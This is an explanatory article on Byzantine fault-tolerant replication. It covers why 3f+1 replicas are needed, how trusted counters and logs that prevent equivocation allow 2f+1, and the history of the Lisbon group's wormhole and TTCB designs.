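# Trusted Hardware Modules and the Number of Replicas Needed to Tolerate Byzantine Faults

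## Why does agreement among untrusted machines normally take 3f+1 replicas?

Byzantine fault tolerance is the area of distributed computing concerned with keeping a service working correctly when some of the machines running it misbehave in any way, such as sending false messages, contradicting themselves or colluding. The machines have to agree on what to do, and on an ordinary network they need at least 3f+1 members to tolerate f bad ones. If every machine has a small trusted hardware module that stops it from sending conflicting messages to different peers, 2f+1 can be enough. Researchers have developed many protocols based on this reduction since the 2000s.

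The agreement problem came out of aircraft control. In the 1970s NASA sponsored SIFT, a project to build an ultra-reliable flight computer from several processors that had to act on one consistent view of the sensor readings (Wu, Yue and colleagues, 2024, *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus*). Engineers at the time generally assumed that three processors could tolerate the failure of one. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that a faulty processor can defeat any traditional three-processor scheme by sending inconsistent information to the other two.

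### The setting

Most of these services use state machine replication, in which each of n machines, called replicas, runs a copy of the same deterministic program from the same starting state. Replicas that execute the same requests in the same order therefore end up in the same state. *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Liskov, 2010) gives the example of a bank whose clients deposit, withdraw and transfer money. If one replica processes a withdrawal before the deposit that covers it, and another processes the deposit first, their balances may differ from then on. The replicas therefore have to agree on the order of the requests.

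A replica with a crash fault stops, but never sends anything false. A replica with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including send false messages, whether because of a software bug, an operator's mistake or an attacker who has taken it over. The letter f stands for the largest number of faulty replicas that the protocol is designed to tolerate. This limit is an assumption, and it only makes sense if replicas fail independently. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) therefore recommends that each machine run a different implementation of the service and of the operating system, with a different root password and a different administrator. This makes every extra replica expensive, which is much of the reason the difference between 3f+1 and 2f+1 matters.

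A protocol must provide both safety, which means that correct replicas never decide differently, and liveness, which means that clients' requests eventually complete. How far it can provide both depends on what it may assume about message delays. If it assumes a known upper limit, an attacker can break that assumption by slowing down the network, which is usually easier than breaking into a machine. If it assumes no limit, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement once even one machine may crash. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) defined an intermediate model that most later protocols use. Under partial synchrony, delays may be arbitrary at first but become bounded after some unknown moment. In a second version of the definition, a bound always holds but nobody knows its value. A protocol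 for this setting must stay safe however late messages arrive, and must make progress once the network settles down.

Replicas also sign their messages. Only the holder of a secret key can compute a digital signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, so a Byzantine replica cannot pass off its own messages as those of a correct replica. It can still sign two contradictory statements with its own key.

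### One liar among three

Equivocation means making conflicting statements to different parties about the same matter. Suppose there are three replicas, a leader L and two peers A and B, and at most one is faulty. When L proposes which request goes first, it sends x to A and y to B.

A and B can tell each other what they received, so A learns that B claims to have received y. Either L sent them different requests, or L honestly sent x to both and B is lying. In the second case, A must follow the honest leader and accept x. A sees exactly the same messages in both cases, so it must accept x in the first case too. By the same reasoning, B must accept y. Roughgarden (2021) explains that an honest node can work out that one of the other two is Byzantine, but either could be framing the other.

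This is the argument of Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, who told it as a story about a commander, two lieutenants and an order to attack or retreat. They extended it to larger groups by simulation: if some protocol let 3f machines survive f liars, then three machines could each simulate a third of the group and survive one liar, which is impossible. (They also warn readers to be "very suspicious" of informal proofs like this one and refer them to the 1980 paper for a rigorous version.)

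Signatures remove the need for 3f+1 replicas only if messages arrive and a replica can notice when one is missing. If L signs its proposals, A and B can show each other what they received, and L's signature under both x and y proves that L is the liar. Under those assumptions, Lamport and colleagues showed that signed messages let three generals cope with one traitor, and larger groups cope with any number.

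Under partial synchrony, A cannot wait indefinitely for B, because B might be the one faulty replica and have crashed. A must therefore be willing to decide after hearing from L alone, and so must B. If the network delays all messages between A and B, L can present request x to A and request y to B, and behave towards each as if the other had crashed. A then decides x and B decides y. The delayed messages prove that L lied, but they arrive only after both have acted.

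Dwork and colleagues prove the general case the same way, replacing the three single machines with three groups of at most f machines each. The middle group lies, and the network is slow between the outer two. The research blog post *On the Impossibility of Byzantine Agreement for n=3f in Partial Synchrony* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2019) calls this a split-brain attack. Under partial synchrony, the minimum is 3f+1 replicas, with or without signatures.

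### Counting the overlap

A counting argument gives the same number and shows why the extra replicas are needed. A quorum is a set of replicas large enough for its matching votes to settle a decision. Let q be the size of a quorum and n the total number of replicas. Since f replicas may be silent, a protocol that waits for more than n − f votes may get stuck, so liveness requires q ≤ n − f. Safety depends on any two quorums overlapping, and they share at least 2q − n replicas.

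With crash faults, two quorums need to share only one replica, because that replica has a record of what the first quorum decided and will report it correctly to the second. So 2q − n must be at least 1, and together with q ≤ n − f this gives n ≥ 2f+1, with quorums of f+1. Liskov explains that the f replicas that did not answer may only have been slow, and up to f of those that did answer may crash afterwards, so f+1 must take part in each operation to ensure that at least one survives with a record of it.

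With Byzantine faults, the replica shared by two quorums may itself be faulty. It can vote for x in one quorum and for y in the other, or accept a request and later report that it never received it. The overlap must therefore contain at least f+1 replicas, so that at least one is correct, which requires 2q − n ≥ f+1. Substituting q = n − f gives n ≥ 3f+1, and with n = 3f+1 each quorum has 2f+1 replicas.

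Castro and Liskov (2002), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, illustrate this with a single stored value. One client writes a new value, and the service confirms the write once n − f replicas have it. Another client then reads the value from a possibly different set of n − f replicas. The two sets may have only n − 2f members in common, and f of those may be faulty, which leaves n − 3f correct replicas that saw the write and also answer the read. If that number is zero, the faulty replicas can report the old value, and no correct replica that answers the read will have the new one.

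| | Faults tolerated (f) | Replicas (n) | Quorum | Smallest overlap | Honest replicas certain to be in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash faults | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Byzantine faults | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Crash faults | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Byzantine faults | 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

In the crash rows, the overlap counts as honest because a replica that crashes never sends false messages. The system in the last row would fail with one replica fewer. With nine replicas, three of them possibly Byzantine, the protocol can wait for only six votes. Two sets of six may share just three members, and all three may be Byzantine.

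*Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) describes a group of four replicas, r0 to r3, in which r1 and r2 are faulty, one more than the group can tolerate. The correct replicas, r0 and r3, temporarily cannot reach each other. The faulty replicas join r0 to form a quorum of three that puts client a's request first, then join r3 to form another quorum of three that puts client b's request first. The two quorums overlap only in r1 and r2. Each client receives enough matching replies to accept the result, even though the service now has two conflicting histories.

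Each liar cast two conflicting votes for the same position in the order, without forging anything or breaking any cryptography. *Dissecting BFT Consensus* (Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues, 2023) calls this behavior, known as equivocation, the "primary culprit" behind the higher replica count. The arithmetic supports this, because the larger overlap is there to outnumber replicas that vote both ways. A group whose members could not do so might manage with a smaller overlap.

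### The phase that guards against a lying leader

Castro and Liskov published Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT) in 1999, and most of the protocols with trusted modules started as modifications of it. PBFT runs on 3f+1 replicas. One of them, the primary or leader, assigns a sequence number to each request, and the others, the backups, check its work. If the leader stalls or appears faulty, the backups replace it through a view change. A view is the period during which one replica leads.

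Liskov describes PBFT as an extension of Viewstamped Replication, an earlier protocol from her group that handles only crashes. In that protocol, the leader announces a number for a request and the other replicas acknowledge it. This settles the number, because a leader that can only crash does not assign the same number to two requests. A Byzantine leader can, and each of its messages will look valid to the replica that receives it. PBFT therefore adds a third phase.

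In the first phase, pre-prepare, the leader sends its proposal that request x has number 1. In the second, prepare, each backup that accepts the proposal sends all the other replicas a message containing the number and a digest (a short cryptographic fingerprint) of the request. A replica counts the request as prepared when it holds the leader's proposal and 2f matching prepare messages from different backups. The leader and these backups make up 2f+1 replicas.

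Suppose f = 1, and the leader, replica 0, sends x to replicas 1 and 2 but y to replica 3, both under sequence number 1. Replicas 1 and 2 exchange matching prepare messages, and x becomes prepared. Replica 3 has the proposal for y but only its own prepare message. It needs one more, which replicas 1 and 2 will not send because correct backups accept only one request per number in a given view. If the leader had sent each backup a different request, none of the requests would have become prepared, and the backups would have started replacing the leader after a timeout. x and y can never both become prepared in the same view, because the two sets of 2f+1 replicas backing them would share a correct member, which would have had to back both.

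Replicas thus deal with a lying leader by comparing proposals during the pre-prepare and prepare phases. The third phase, commit, preserves the request when the leader changes. Liskov points out that commit messages correspond to the plain acknowledgements of the crash-only protocol. A replica that has prepared a request announces this to everyone, and executes the request once it has collected 2f+1 such announcements and executed all requests with lower numbers. By then a quorum has prepared the request. Any later leader must consult a quorum before it starts, so it will learn of the request from at least one honest replica and keep it in its place. The client accepts a result once f+1 replicas have returned it, because at least one of them must be honest.

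This comparison requires many messages. In both the prepare and commit phases, replicas send messages to all their peers, so traffic grows with the square of the number of replicas. Across all three phases, a single request takes 24 messages with four replicas and 180 with ten, though real systems reduce the number per request by handling many requests in one batch. Castro and Liskov still found that a file service built on their protocol ran only 3% slower than the standard unreplicated one.

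### Terms for the hardware

A trusted module is a small component in a replica that designers assume will keep working correctly, or stop, even when the rest of the replica, called the host, is Byzantine. A faulty host can fail to call the module or discard its output, but by assumption it cannot change what the module computes.

Many of these modules contain little more than a monotonic counter, which can only go up. The module attaches the next counter value to a message and signs the pair. If it has bound value 17 to one message, the next message gets 18 or higher, so no second message can have value 17. A message certificate is a signed statement that binds one message to one counter value or to one position in a log.

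Several kinds of hardware provide such counters. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a standardised security chip that stores keys and offers a fixed set of functions, including monotonic counters. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the machine's own operating system and operator. It is more flexible than a TPM because it can run any program the developer puts inside the isolated region, often called an enclave. Intel's SGX is the TEE that appears most often in this literature, and Gupta and colleagues also mention Amazon's AWS Nitro.

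Someone at a distance needs a reason to believe that a given key belongs to a genuine module and not to an imitation written by the host. Remote attestation provides it: the hardware signs a measurement, in practice a hash, of the code it has loaded, and the distant party checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. That identifies the program. Whether the program is free of bugs is a separate question. (Papers on these protocols often use "attestation" for message certificates as well, which are statements about a message and not about code.)

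The last term, sealing, refers to encrypting a module's state so that the host can store it on disk. An enclave loses its memory contents when the power goes off, so a module that must preserve its counter value needs to seal it. Only the same code on the same processor can obtain the encryption key. The host cannot read the sealed state or alter it undetected, but it chooses which saved copy to return after a restart.

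## Why does preventing equivocation bring the number down to 2f+1?

Suppose that each of the three replicas in the earlier example, the leader L and its peers A and B, has a trusted module. Each module certifies at most one statement per slot (a position in the order of requests), and the replicas ignore any proposal or vote that lacks a certificate for its slot. If L attempts the split-brain attack, it obtains a certificate that puts request x in slot 1 and sends it to A. To deceive B, it also needs a certificate that puts request y in slot 1, but its module won't issue one because it has already certified x for that slot. L can therefore only send B the same request x or send it nothing.

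Any two of the three replicas now form a quorum. A can decide x with its own vote and L's, even if B has crashed. B cannot gather two votes for y, because A and L have both used their votes for slot 1 on x.

The same holds for larger groups. With 2f+1 replicas and quorums of f+1, any two quorums share at least 2(f+1) − (2f+1) = 1 replica. That one replica is enough even if it is faulty, because its module lets it cast only one vote for the slot, and both quorums must have counted that vote. Without modules, the overlap must contain f+1 replicas so that at least one is honest. For f = 3, modules reduce the number of replicas needed from ten to seven.

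A faulty replica in the overlap could also vote for x and later deny having heard of it. Its peers can detect this because counter values are consecutive, so leaving out the vote for x would leave a gap. If the replica's last certificate was numbered 17, its next statement will be numbered 18, and its peers can refuse to accept that statement until the replica has shown them the first 17.

In *Let It TEE*, Leinweber and Hartenstein (2023) applied the smaller quorum to DAG-Rider, which needs 3f+1 replicas. They gave every replica a trusted counter, replaced the broadcast step with one that uses it, and cut the quorum from 2f+1 to a bare majority. They left the rest of the protocol unchanged, and the proofs that rely on overlapping quorums still held. Each message grew only by a counter value and a signature. The result is theoretical, and they leave performance measurements to later work.

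### Proof that a replica can pass on

L may also send x to A, send nothing to B, and then crash. A has already decided x, so B has to learn x from A. But A might be the faulty one, so B needs a way to check that x came from L.

Clement, Junqueira and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, showed that the lower number depends on this. They define the two capabilities separately. Non-equivocation attaches a number k to each message m from a replica p, and guarantees that k cannot validate two different messages:

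valid_p(k, m) and valid_p(k, m′) together imply m = m′.

Transferable authentication requires that if A checks the evidence that p sent m and forwards both to B, B gets the same result from the same check.

Digital signatures have this property, since anyone with the public key can check them. A message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that takes less computation and uses a secret key shared by sender and receiver, normally lacks it. A and L can both compute the code for a message between them, so A cannot use it to prove to B that L sent the message. *uBFT* (2022), a paper on replication with microsecond delays, notes that attaching a separate MAC for each receiver does not help either. MACs become transferable if only the modules hold the key. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Veronese, Correia and colleagues, 2013) describes a counter of this kind, in which each module can check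 the others' certificates but no host can forge one.

Clement and colleagues worked in an asynchronous system, where messages arrive eventually but with no limit on the delay. Each capability on its own leaves the minimum where it was:

| | Replicas cannot pass on proof | Replicas can pass on proof |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty replicas can equivocate | 3f+1 | 3f+1 |
| Faulty replicas cannot equivocate | 3f+1 | 2f+1 |

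They proved the lower bounds for reliable broadcast, a task in which one sender has a message for everyone. If the sender is correct, the correct replicas must deliver its message, meaning they accept it as final. If any correct replica delivers a message, all correct replicas must deliver the same one. This is easier than consensus because nobody has to deliver anything if the sender is faulty, so wherever reliable broadcast is impossible, consensus and state machine replication are impossible too.

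The argument for the case of non-equivocation without transferable proof uses four runs. Clement and colleagues use three groups of f replicas, but one machine per group is enough to illustrate the argument. The sender is L.

1. B crashes at the start. L broadcasts y, and L and A deliver it without waiting for B.
2. L broadcasts y and crashes after A has delivered it. B is correct, but nothing from L ever reaches it. Since A has delivered y, B must eventually deliver y too, and it has only A's word for it.
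3. All three are correct, but L's messages to B are very slow. B sees what it saw in run 2, so it delivers y.
4. L broadcasts x. A is faulty and sends B exactly the messages it sent in run 3, as if L had broadcast y. L's own messages to B are slow again. B delivers y, and L delivers x.

Two correct replicas have now delivered different messages, although nobody equivocated. L sent only x, and A consistently made the same false claim, that L had sent y. A module in A would not have prevented this, because A never contradicted itself. If L had signed its message, A could not have shown B a y with L's signature, and B would have kept waiting.

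Decentralized Thoughts' *Neither non-equivocation nor transferability alone is enough for tolerating minority corruptions* (2021) points out a possible way around this argument. L could wait to hear what B received before delivering anything, and the two might then settle on y together. That would violate the rule that a correct sender's message is delivered, but L and B would agree. Some task weaker than reliable broadcast may therefore be possible with 2f+1 replicas and non-equivocation alone.

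In the opposite case, where messages are signed but nothing prevents equivocation, the split-brain attack works again, because the signatures that prove L's equivocation reach A and B only after both have delivered.

Clement and colleagues presented their result as a correction to the two papers that had introduced the modules, one by Chun and colleagues and the other on TrInc, a trusted counter published in 2009. Those papers gave the impression that preventing equivocation was enough, but their protocols were sound because both also used signatures. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the Tendermint blockchain protocol, likewise states that Tendermint can tolerate just under half of its voting members being Byzantine, instead of just under a third, if it has both a trusted log and signatures, but not with non-equivocation alone.

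### Turning a crash-tolerant protocol into a Byzantine one

To show that the two capabilities together are enough, Clement and colleagues gave a general method for converting any protocol that tolerates f crashes into one that tolerates f Byzantine faults, with the same number of replicas and messages.

The recipe adds a layer between the protocol and the network. When a replica sends its k-th message, the layer attaches the number k and a record of everything the replica has received and sent so far, then signs the whole package. The receiver checks this signature and those on the messages inside the record, and checks that k matches the length of the record. Then it runs a fresh copy of the sender's program on the recorded inputs and confirms that the program produces the recorded outputs. The messages in the record came with their own records, which the receiver checks in the same way.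 If any check fails, it discards the message.

Signatures stop a replica from inventing inputs, and the replay stops it from sending anything the program would not have sent. A faulty replica could still cheat in one way, by running the program twice on different genuine inputs and showing one run to A and the other to B. Each run would pass every check. Non-equivocation rules this out, because both runs would need a message numbered k and the replica can use that number only once.

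The faulty replica can now only follow the program or withhold messages. If it sends more messages to A than to B, B has a shorter version of the same history, as it would on a slow network. Consensus protocols that tolerate f crashes with 2f+1 replicas already exist, so the recipe yields protocols that tolerate f Byzantine faults with the same number of replicas.

Clement and colleagues call replaying almost the whole system for every message "clearly not a practical strategy", and they suggest reusing earlier checks and agreeing on checkpoints. In 2022, Ben-David, Chan and Shi published a general method whose communication grows polynomially instead of exponentially. Correia, Veronese and Lung had already given a method specifically for converting crash-tolerant consensus algorithms in *Asynchronous Byzantine Consensus with 2f+1 Processes* (2010). Designers of practical protocols mostly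 skip the general methods and build in only the checks their own protocol needs.

### What a faulty replica can still do

A module that only counts and signs is much weaker than the full recipe, because it certifies whatever its host gives it. *Breaking Fault Lines* (2026), which deals with groups where only some replicas have modules, assumes that an attacker who controls the host can call the module with any input and can delay, replay or reorder its inputs and outputs.

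The module cannot force a faulty leader to send messages, so the leader can still stop proposing requests or propose them slowly, and the backups still need timeouts and view changes. The leader can also send a proposal to only some replicas. The skipped replicas will notice a gap in the counter values when the next proposal arrives, and can get the missing message, with its certificate, from a peer. Replaying an old message achieves little, since correct replicas reject a counter value that they have already accepted.

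Consistent lies are harder to deal with. Suppose a bank account holds 100 and a faulty replica tells every client that the account holds 50. The replica can get a valid certificate for each reply, and non-equivocation doesn't stop it because it never contradicts itself. A client can detect the lie only by comparing the reply with those from other replicas.

Some designs add checks that narrow these possibilities. In Leinweber and Hartenstein's protocol, each message must refer to messages from a majority of replicas in the previous round, and the receiver waits until it has those messages. Together with the broadcast step, this limits faulty replicas to omission faults, in which they fail to send messages they should have sent. Madsen's doctoral thesis (2023) describes how to use trusted execution environments to reduce Byzantine faults to omission faults in any distributed algorithm.

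### Why the number stops at 2f+1

The number cannot go below 2f+1 as long as clients compare results, as the lying bank replica shows. With only 2f replicas, f correct ones could report 100 while f faulty ones report 50, and the client could not tell which was right. Veronese and colleagues call 2f+1 the minimum because majority voting works only if a majority of the replicas are correct.

A module that ran the entire service could make false results impossible, but 2f replicas would still be too few to agree on an order. Up to f of them may have crashed, so the other f must be able to continue without them. If the network splits the replicas into two groups of f, neither group can tell whether the other has crashed, so both may continue and put different requests in the same slot. The module can't prevent this, because no replica has sent a false message. Crash-tolerant protocols need more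 than 2f replicas for the same reason.

Reliable broadcast has no such limit, because it does not involve voting. *Asynchronous Byzantine Consensus with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (Amoussou-Guenou, Herlihy and Potop-Butucaru, 2024) gives a version that works as long as at least one replica is correct, and only the sender needs a module. The sender certifies its message with counter value 1 and sends it to everyone. Each replica that receives a valid copy forwards it with its certificate to all the others and delivers it. Two correct replicas could deliver different messages only if the module had certified two messages with the value 1.

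They then built a consensus protocol on this broadcast, and there they needed 2f+1 replicas again. It proceeds in rounds of two steps:

- Each replica broadcasts the value it currently favours and waits for n − f messages. If more than half of all replicas favour the same value v, it marks v as ready.
- Each replica broadcasts again, including the mark if it has one. If more than half of all replicas have marked v, it decides v. If it sees at least one mark, it adopts v for the next round. If it sees none, it picks a value at random.

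Suppose A decides v because f+1 replicas out of 2f+1 have marked it. B has also waited for f+1 messages, so at least one of them came from a replica whose mark A counted. That replica may be faulty, but the broadcast guarantees that A and B received the same message from it, so B adopts v. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's impossibility result doesn't apply here because it covers only deterministic protocols, and this one makes random choices. With these choices, the probability that a replica remains undecided approaches zero as the rounds continue.

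This protocol is far more efficient than the general method but uses the same techniques. Replicas sign each message and attach the messages from the previous step that justify it, and other replicas ignore any message without a justification. The protocol also needs a cryptographic method that stops faulty replicas from misreporting their random choices.

### Are all trusted modules equally powerful?

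Shared memory with access control also prevents equivocation, as logs and counters do. For example, each replica might have a register that only it can write to but all replicas can read. *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (Ben-David and Nayak, 2021) shows that such memory is strictly more powerful than logs and counters, assuming signatures in both cases.

The difference appears when the network separates two correct replicas. With shared memory, each replica writes its message to its own register and then reads all the others. Whichever of the two writes later will find the other's message when it reads. Ben-David and Nayak call this guarantee unidirectionality. When two correct replicas send each other a message in the same round, at least one receives the other's before moving on to the next round.

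When f is greater than 1, trusted counters and logs cannot guarantee that at least one of any two correct replicas hears from the other before moving on, because the certificates they produce still have to cross the network. With five replicas and f = 2, the network could delay everything that replicas P and R send. The other three must move on without them, since both might have crashed. P hears from those three but must move on without R, which might have crashed, and R must move on without P for the same reason. P and R are both correct, yet neither has heard from the other. This cannot happen when f = 1, because every other replica has to hear from P or R before it moves on and can then pass the message along.

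Shared memory can also do everything that trusted logs and counters do. Ben-David and Nayak show how 2f+1 replicas with unidirectional rounds can build a broadcast that prevents equivocation. Each replica signs and forwards the value it received from the sender, and continues only if it collects f+1 matching copies and sees no conflicting one. If the sender gave different values to two correct replicas, at least one of them will see the conflict and stop.

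Signatures also affect how many replicas are needed. *You can lie but not deny* (2025) studies registers that imitate some properties of signatures without using any. It shows that ordinary single-writer registers without signatures cannot implement a certain simple shared object when n is between 3 and 3f, but the new registers can. Building the new registers from ordinary ones without signatures takes more than 3f replicas.

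The extra power of shared memory does not reduce the number of replicas needed. With either kind of hardware, 2f+1 replicas are enough for what Ben-David and Nayak call weak agreement, but not for strong agreement, in which the outcome must be the input of a correct replica. Strong agreement needs more than 3f replicas in any asynchronous or partially synchronous system. With signatures and a known limit on message delays, 2f+1 are enough for strong agreement too. Weak agreement is usually enough for replicated services, because their replicas agree on client requests, and a faulty replica cannot forge a client's signature.

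## Where did the idea of a partly trusted machine come from?

Protocols with 2f+1 replicas assume that an attacker can take over a machine but not a small module inside it. In the early 2000s, researchers at the University of Lisbon turned this assumption into a general model of distributed systems and designed the first replicated service that relied on it.

Security engineers at the time had two standard approaches. They could build a protected core that checked every access to a machine's resources and hope that no intruder got past it, or they could assume that any machine might behave arbitrarily and run Byzantine protocols. In *The Design of a COTS Real-Time Distributed Security Kernel (Extended Version)*, Correia, Veríssimo and Neves (2001) argued that any limit on what an intruder will do is hard to justify, and that tolerating arbitrary behaviour everywhere takes too many resources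 for most online services. They proposed making different assumptions about different parts of the same system, provided that designers could justify each one.

Trusted components were not new. For example, security protocols had long relied on trusted third parties. But Bessani, Correia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Vivisecting the Dissection* that the models behind these systems treated all parts alike, so nobody had to state what the trusted part guaranteed or why.

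### Wormholes

Paulo Veríssimo, who led much of this work, called the stronger parts wormholes, after the hypothetical shortcuts through space. His *Travelling through Wormholes* (2006) describes a system made up mostly of a "payload" part, where applications run and exchange messages. Payload processes may be Byzantine, and their messages may take any amount of time. The wormhole is a small subsystem with stronger guarantees, for example that it fails only by crashing and always responds within a known time. Payload processes can reach it only through a gateway with a defined interface, and they use it only for the few steps they cannot do safely themselves.

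A wormhole can be local, with an isolated module in each machine, or distributed, with modules that communicate over a channel of their own.

A wormhole's guarantees stop at the gateway. If a function is guaranteed to run within ten milliseconds, that limit covers the time between the call and the result at the gateway. The payload process may still take hours to make the call or use the result. Veríssimo compares this to someone whose alarm clock rings on time but who falls asleep again and gets up two hours late.

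Partial synchrony also adds a stronger assumption to a weak system, but that assumption applies to the whole network, and the designer can only wait for the network to stabilize. Some earlier research on "hybrid" faults assumed that some faulty machines would send false messages and others would only crash. Veríssimo objected that nothing in those systems made the assumptions true. With a wormhole, engineers build one part of the system to have the required property, and the rest can stay as unreliable as before.

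### The Trusted Timely Computing Base

The Lisbon group's main example was the Trusted Timely Computing Base (TTCB), a distributed wormhole. Each participating machine contained a local module, and the modules communicated over a private network called the control channel. The designers assumed that a module could crash but never give a wrong result, even under attack. The modules also had synchronised clocks and could carry out certain operations within a known time.

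They also made strong assumptions about the channel. It had to deliver every uncorrupted packet within a known time, lose only a limited number of packets in any period, and never split into parts that could not reach each other. It also had to let the modules detect forged or corrupted packets and prevent outsiders from reading the traffic.

The prototype used ordinary components. The module ran inside a hardened Linux kernel with real-time extensions, though it could have run on a separate circuit board instead. Each machine had a second network card for a separate Ethernet network, and the software limited traffic on this network to keep delays bounded. The TTCB offered only a few services, such as agreement on a small block of data, random numbers, trusted timestamps and checks on whether an operation had finished in time.

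A process still had to call its module through the machine's operating system, which an attacker might control. Communication with the TTCB therefore began with a key exchange. The process picked a secret key, encrypted it and a random challenge with the module's public key, and sent both to the module. The module signed the challenge to prove its identity, and the two then used the secret key to protect their messages. The exchange was vulnerable because the process needed random data to create the key, and a malicious operating system could supply data it could predict. Correia and colleagues recommended drawing on many different sources, preferably outside the system's control, but acknowledged that the problem was hard to handle.

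### Ordering requests with 2f+1 replicas

The group first used the TTCB to broadcast messages reliably. In 2004, Correia, Neves and Veríssimo, in *How to Tolerate Half Less One Byzantine Nodes in Practical Distributed Systems*, added a service that numbered messages and used it to build state machine replication with 2f+1 replicas. Each replica has a TTCB module, but the clients do not need one. The protocol works as follows:

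1. A client sends a request to one replica, the sender, together with a separate MAC for each replica. These let every replica check that nobody has altered the request.
2. The sender checks its own MAC, sends the request to the other replicas over the ordinary network, and gives its module a hash of the request.
3. Each replica that receives the request checks its MAC and gives its module a hash of what it received. If this differs from the sender's hash, the module reports an error and the replica discards the request.
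4. The modules share these hashes over the control channel. Once f+1 replicas, including the sender, have submitted the same hash as the sender, one module acting as coordinator gives the request the next number. It tells the other modules the number, the hash and which replicas submitted it.
5. The replicas get this information from their modules. Those that have the request, apart from the sender, forward it to any replica that did not submit the hash. Each replica executes requests in numerical order and replies to the client.
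6. The client accepts a result once f+1 replicas have returned it. If too few reply in time, it sends the request to another f replicas. It has then tried f+1 in total, so at least one of them is correct.

Suppose there are three replicas, L, A and B, and the sender, L, is faulty. L gives its module the hash of request x and sends x to A, but sends request y to B under the same message number. A's hash matches L's, which makes f+1 = 2 matching hashes, so the coordinator assigns number 1 to x. B's hash does not match, so B discards y. A detects that B did not submit the hash of x and forwards x to it. B checks x against the hash from its own module, and both correct replicas execute x as request 1. If L had sent x to no other replica, only L would have submitted its hash, and the coordinator would not have numbered x. The client would then have tried another replica.

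The threshold of f+1 ensures that at least one correct replica has the request and can pass it on. Otherwise the coordinator might number a request that no correct replica could obtain, and every later request would have to wait for it. The correct replicas must also be able to reach the threshold without help from the faulty ones, so n − f ≥ f+1, which gives n ≥ 2f+1.

The private channel also lets replicas pass on proof of what they received, which Clement and colleagues later showed to be necessary. B can check a forwarded request against the correct hash from its own module, so the protocol needs no digital signatures.

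The replicas do not need a view change either, because the coordinator is a module and can fail only by crashing. If it crashes, another module that has received its announcements takes over. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's impossibility result does not apply, because the agreement takes place inside the TTCB, where delays have a known limit.

The control channel has limited capacity and carries only hashes. In the worst case, a request takes two rounds of messages on the ordinary network and one run of the ordering service. The number of messages grows with the square of the number of replicas if the client contacts one replica, and with the cube if it must contact f+1, though batching reduces the messages needed per request. Correia and colleagues derived these figures by analysing the protocol. They were still implementing the system and had not measured its speed.

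### What makes a component worth trusting

Veríssimo called the method of building systems from parts with different guarantees architectural hybridization. Bessani and colleagues, who include both Correia and Veríssimo, summarise it in five principles:

- Interposition: the trusted component controls every resource that its guarantees depend on, and nothing else can reach those resources directly.
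- Shielding: no outside fault or attack can affect the component, even through its own interface.
- Validation: the designers check the component thoroughly enough to justify relying on it.
- Stated properties: the designers specify exactly what the component guarantees, and the proofs of the protocol use those guarantees as assumptions.
- A single interface: the rest of the machine can communicate with the component only through a well-defined interface, where its guarantees hold regardless of what happens outside.

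The ordering service shows how an interface can shield a trusted module. A faulty replica can call its module with false information, such as the wrong threshold or list of participants. The TTCB identifies each run by its participants, threshold, message number and sender. If a replica changes any of these, the TTCB treats the call as part of a different run, and the real one is unaffected. Shielding a component this way is much harder if it takes open-ended instructions, as an AI agent does.

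Intel's SGX, by contrast, violates the shielding principle when an enclave saves its sealed state on the host's disk, because the host can later give the enclave an old copy.

The principles also distinguish trusted components from trustworthy ones. A component is trusted if the system depends on it to behave correctly, and trustworthy if there are good reasons to expect that it will. A chip that a protocol's description calls trusted may therefore not be trustworthy. Bessani and colleagues want components to be both, and complain that many protocol designers adopted commercial hardware without checking that it had the properties their proofs assumed.

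In 2002, before SGX, Castro and Liskov extended PBFT with proactive recovery, which periodically restarts replicas to remove intruders. They assumed each machine had a trusted counter to keep time. Three years later, researchers in Lisbon showed that resilient proactive recovery is impossible to implement without a suitable architecture around such components.

### Why the module became local

The control channel makes the ordering service simple, but it is a strong assumption. A second Ethernet network is reasonable when all the replicas are in one building, but those replicas may fail together. If they are spread across sites and administrators, the private network has to span those sites too. Correia and colleagues suggested virtual private networks over ISDN or Frame Relay, the telecommunications services of the time. The TTCB would then depend on outside companies to keep delays within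 the limit.

If the channel exceeded that limit, the modules might treat a slow coordinator as crashed and replace it while it was still running. The two coordinators could then give the same number to different requests. Protocols designed for partial synchrony stay safe despite such delays. Correia and colleagues noted that the ordering service did not strictly need a time limit, because the modules could use randomisation or some other way around the impossibility result. But the modules would still need a secure network, and the agreement protocol inside the TTCB would become more complicated.

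Veríssimo himself gave a reason to prefer local modules. He argued that designers should judge an assumption partly by its coverage, meaning how confident they can be that it will hold in practice. In an open system like the internet, for example, a local function is much more likely to finish within a known time than a message is to arrive within a known time, so a system that relies on the local function is safer. He thought a dedicated network could be built well enough to earn similar confidence, but he presented the TTCB's timing services as a proof of concept and expected simpler wormholes to follow, including purely local ones.

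The TTCB was also hard to verify. Veronese and colleagues argue that a trusted component must be simple enough to verify, and they criticise the TTCB for being distributed and offering several services. Correia (2013), in *BFT State Machine Replication with 2f+1 Replicas*, likewise describes the ordering wormhole as complex because it had to run its own agreement protocol.

In 2007, Chun and colleagues introduced a local module, the trusted log A2M, and the trusted counters TrInc and USIG followed from 2009 on. Each module certifies messages for its own host, and the hosts send the certificates over the ordinary network. This removed the need for a private channel between modules and made it possible to use standard security chips such as the TPM, which Correia calls "a commercial wormhole".

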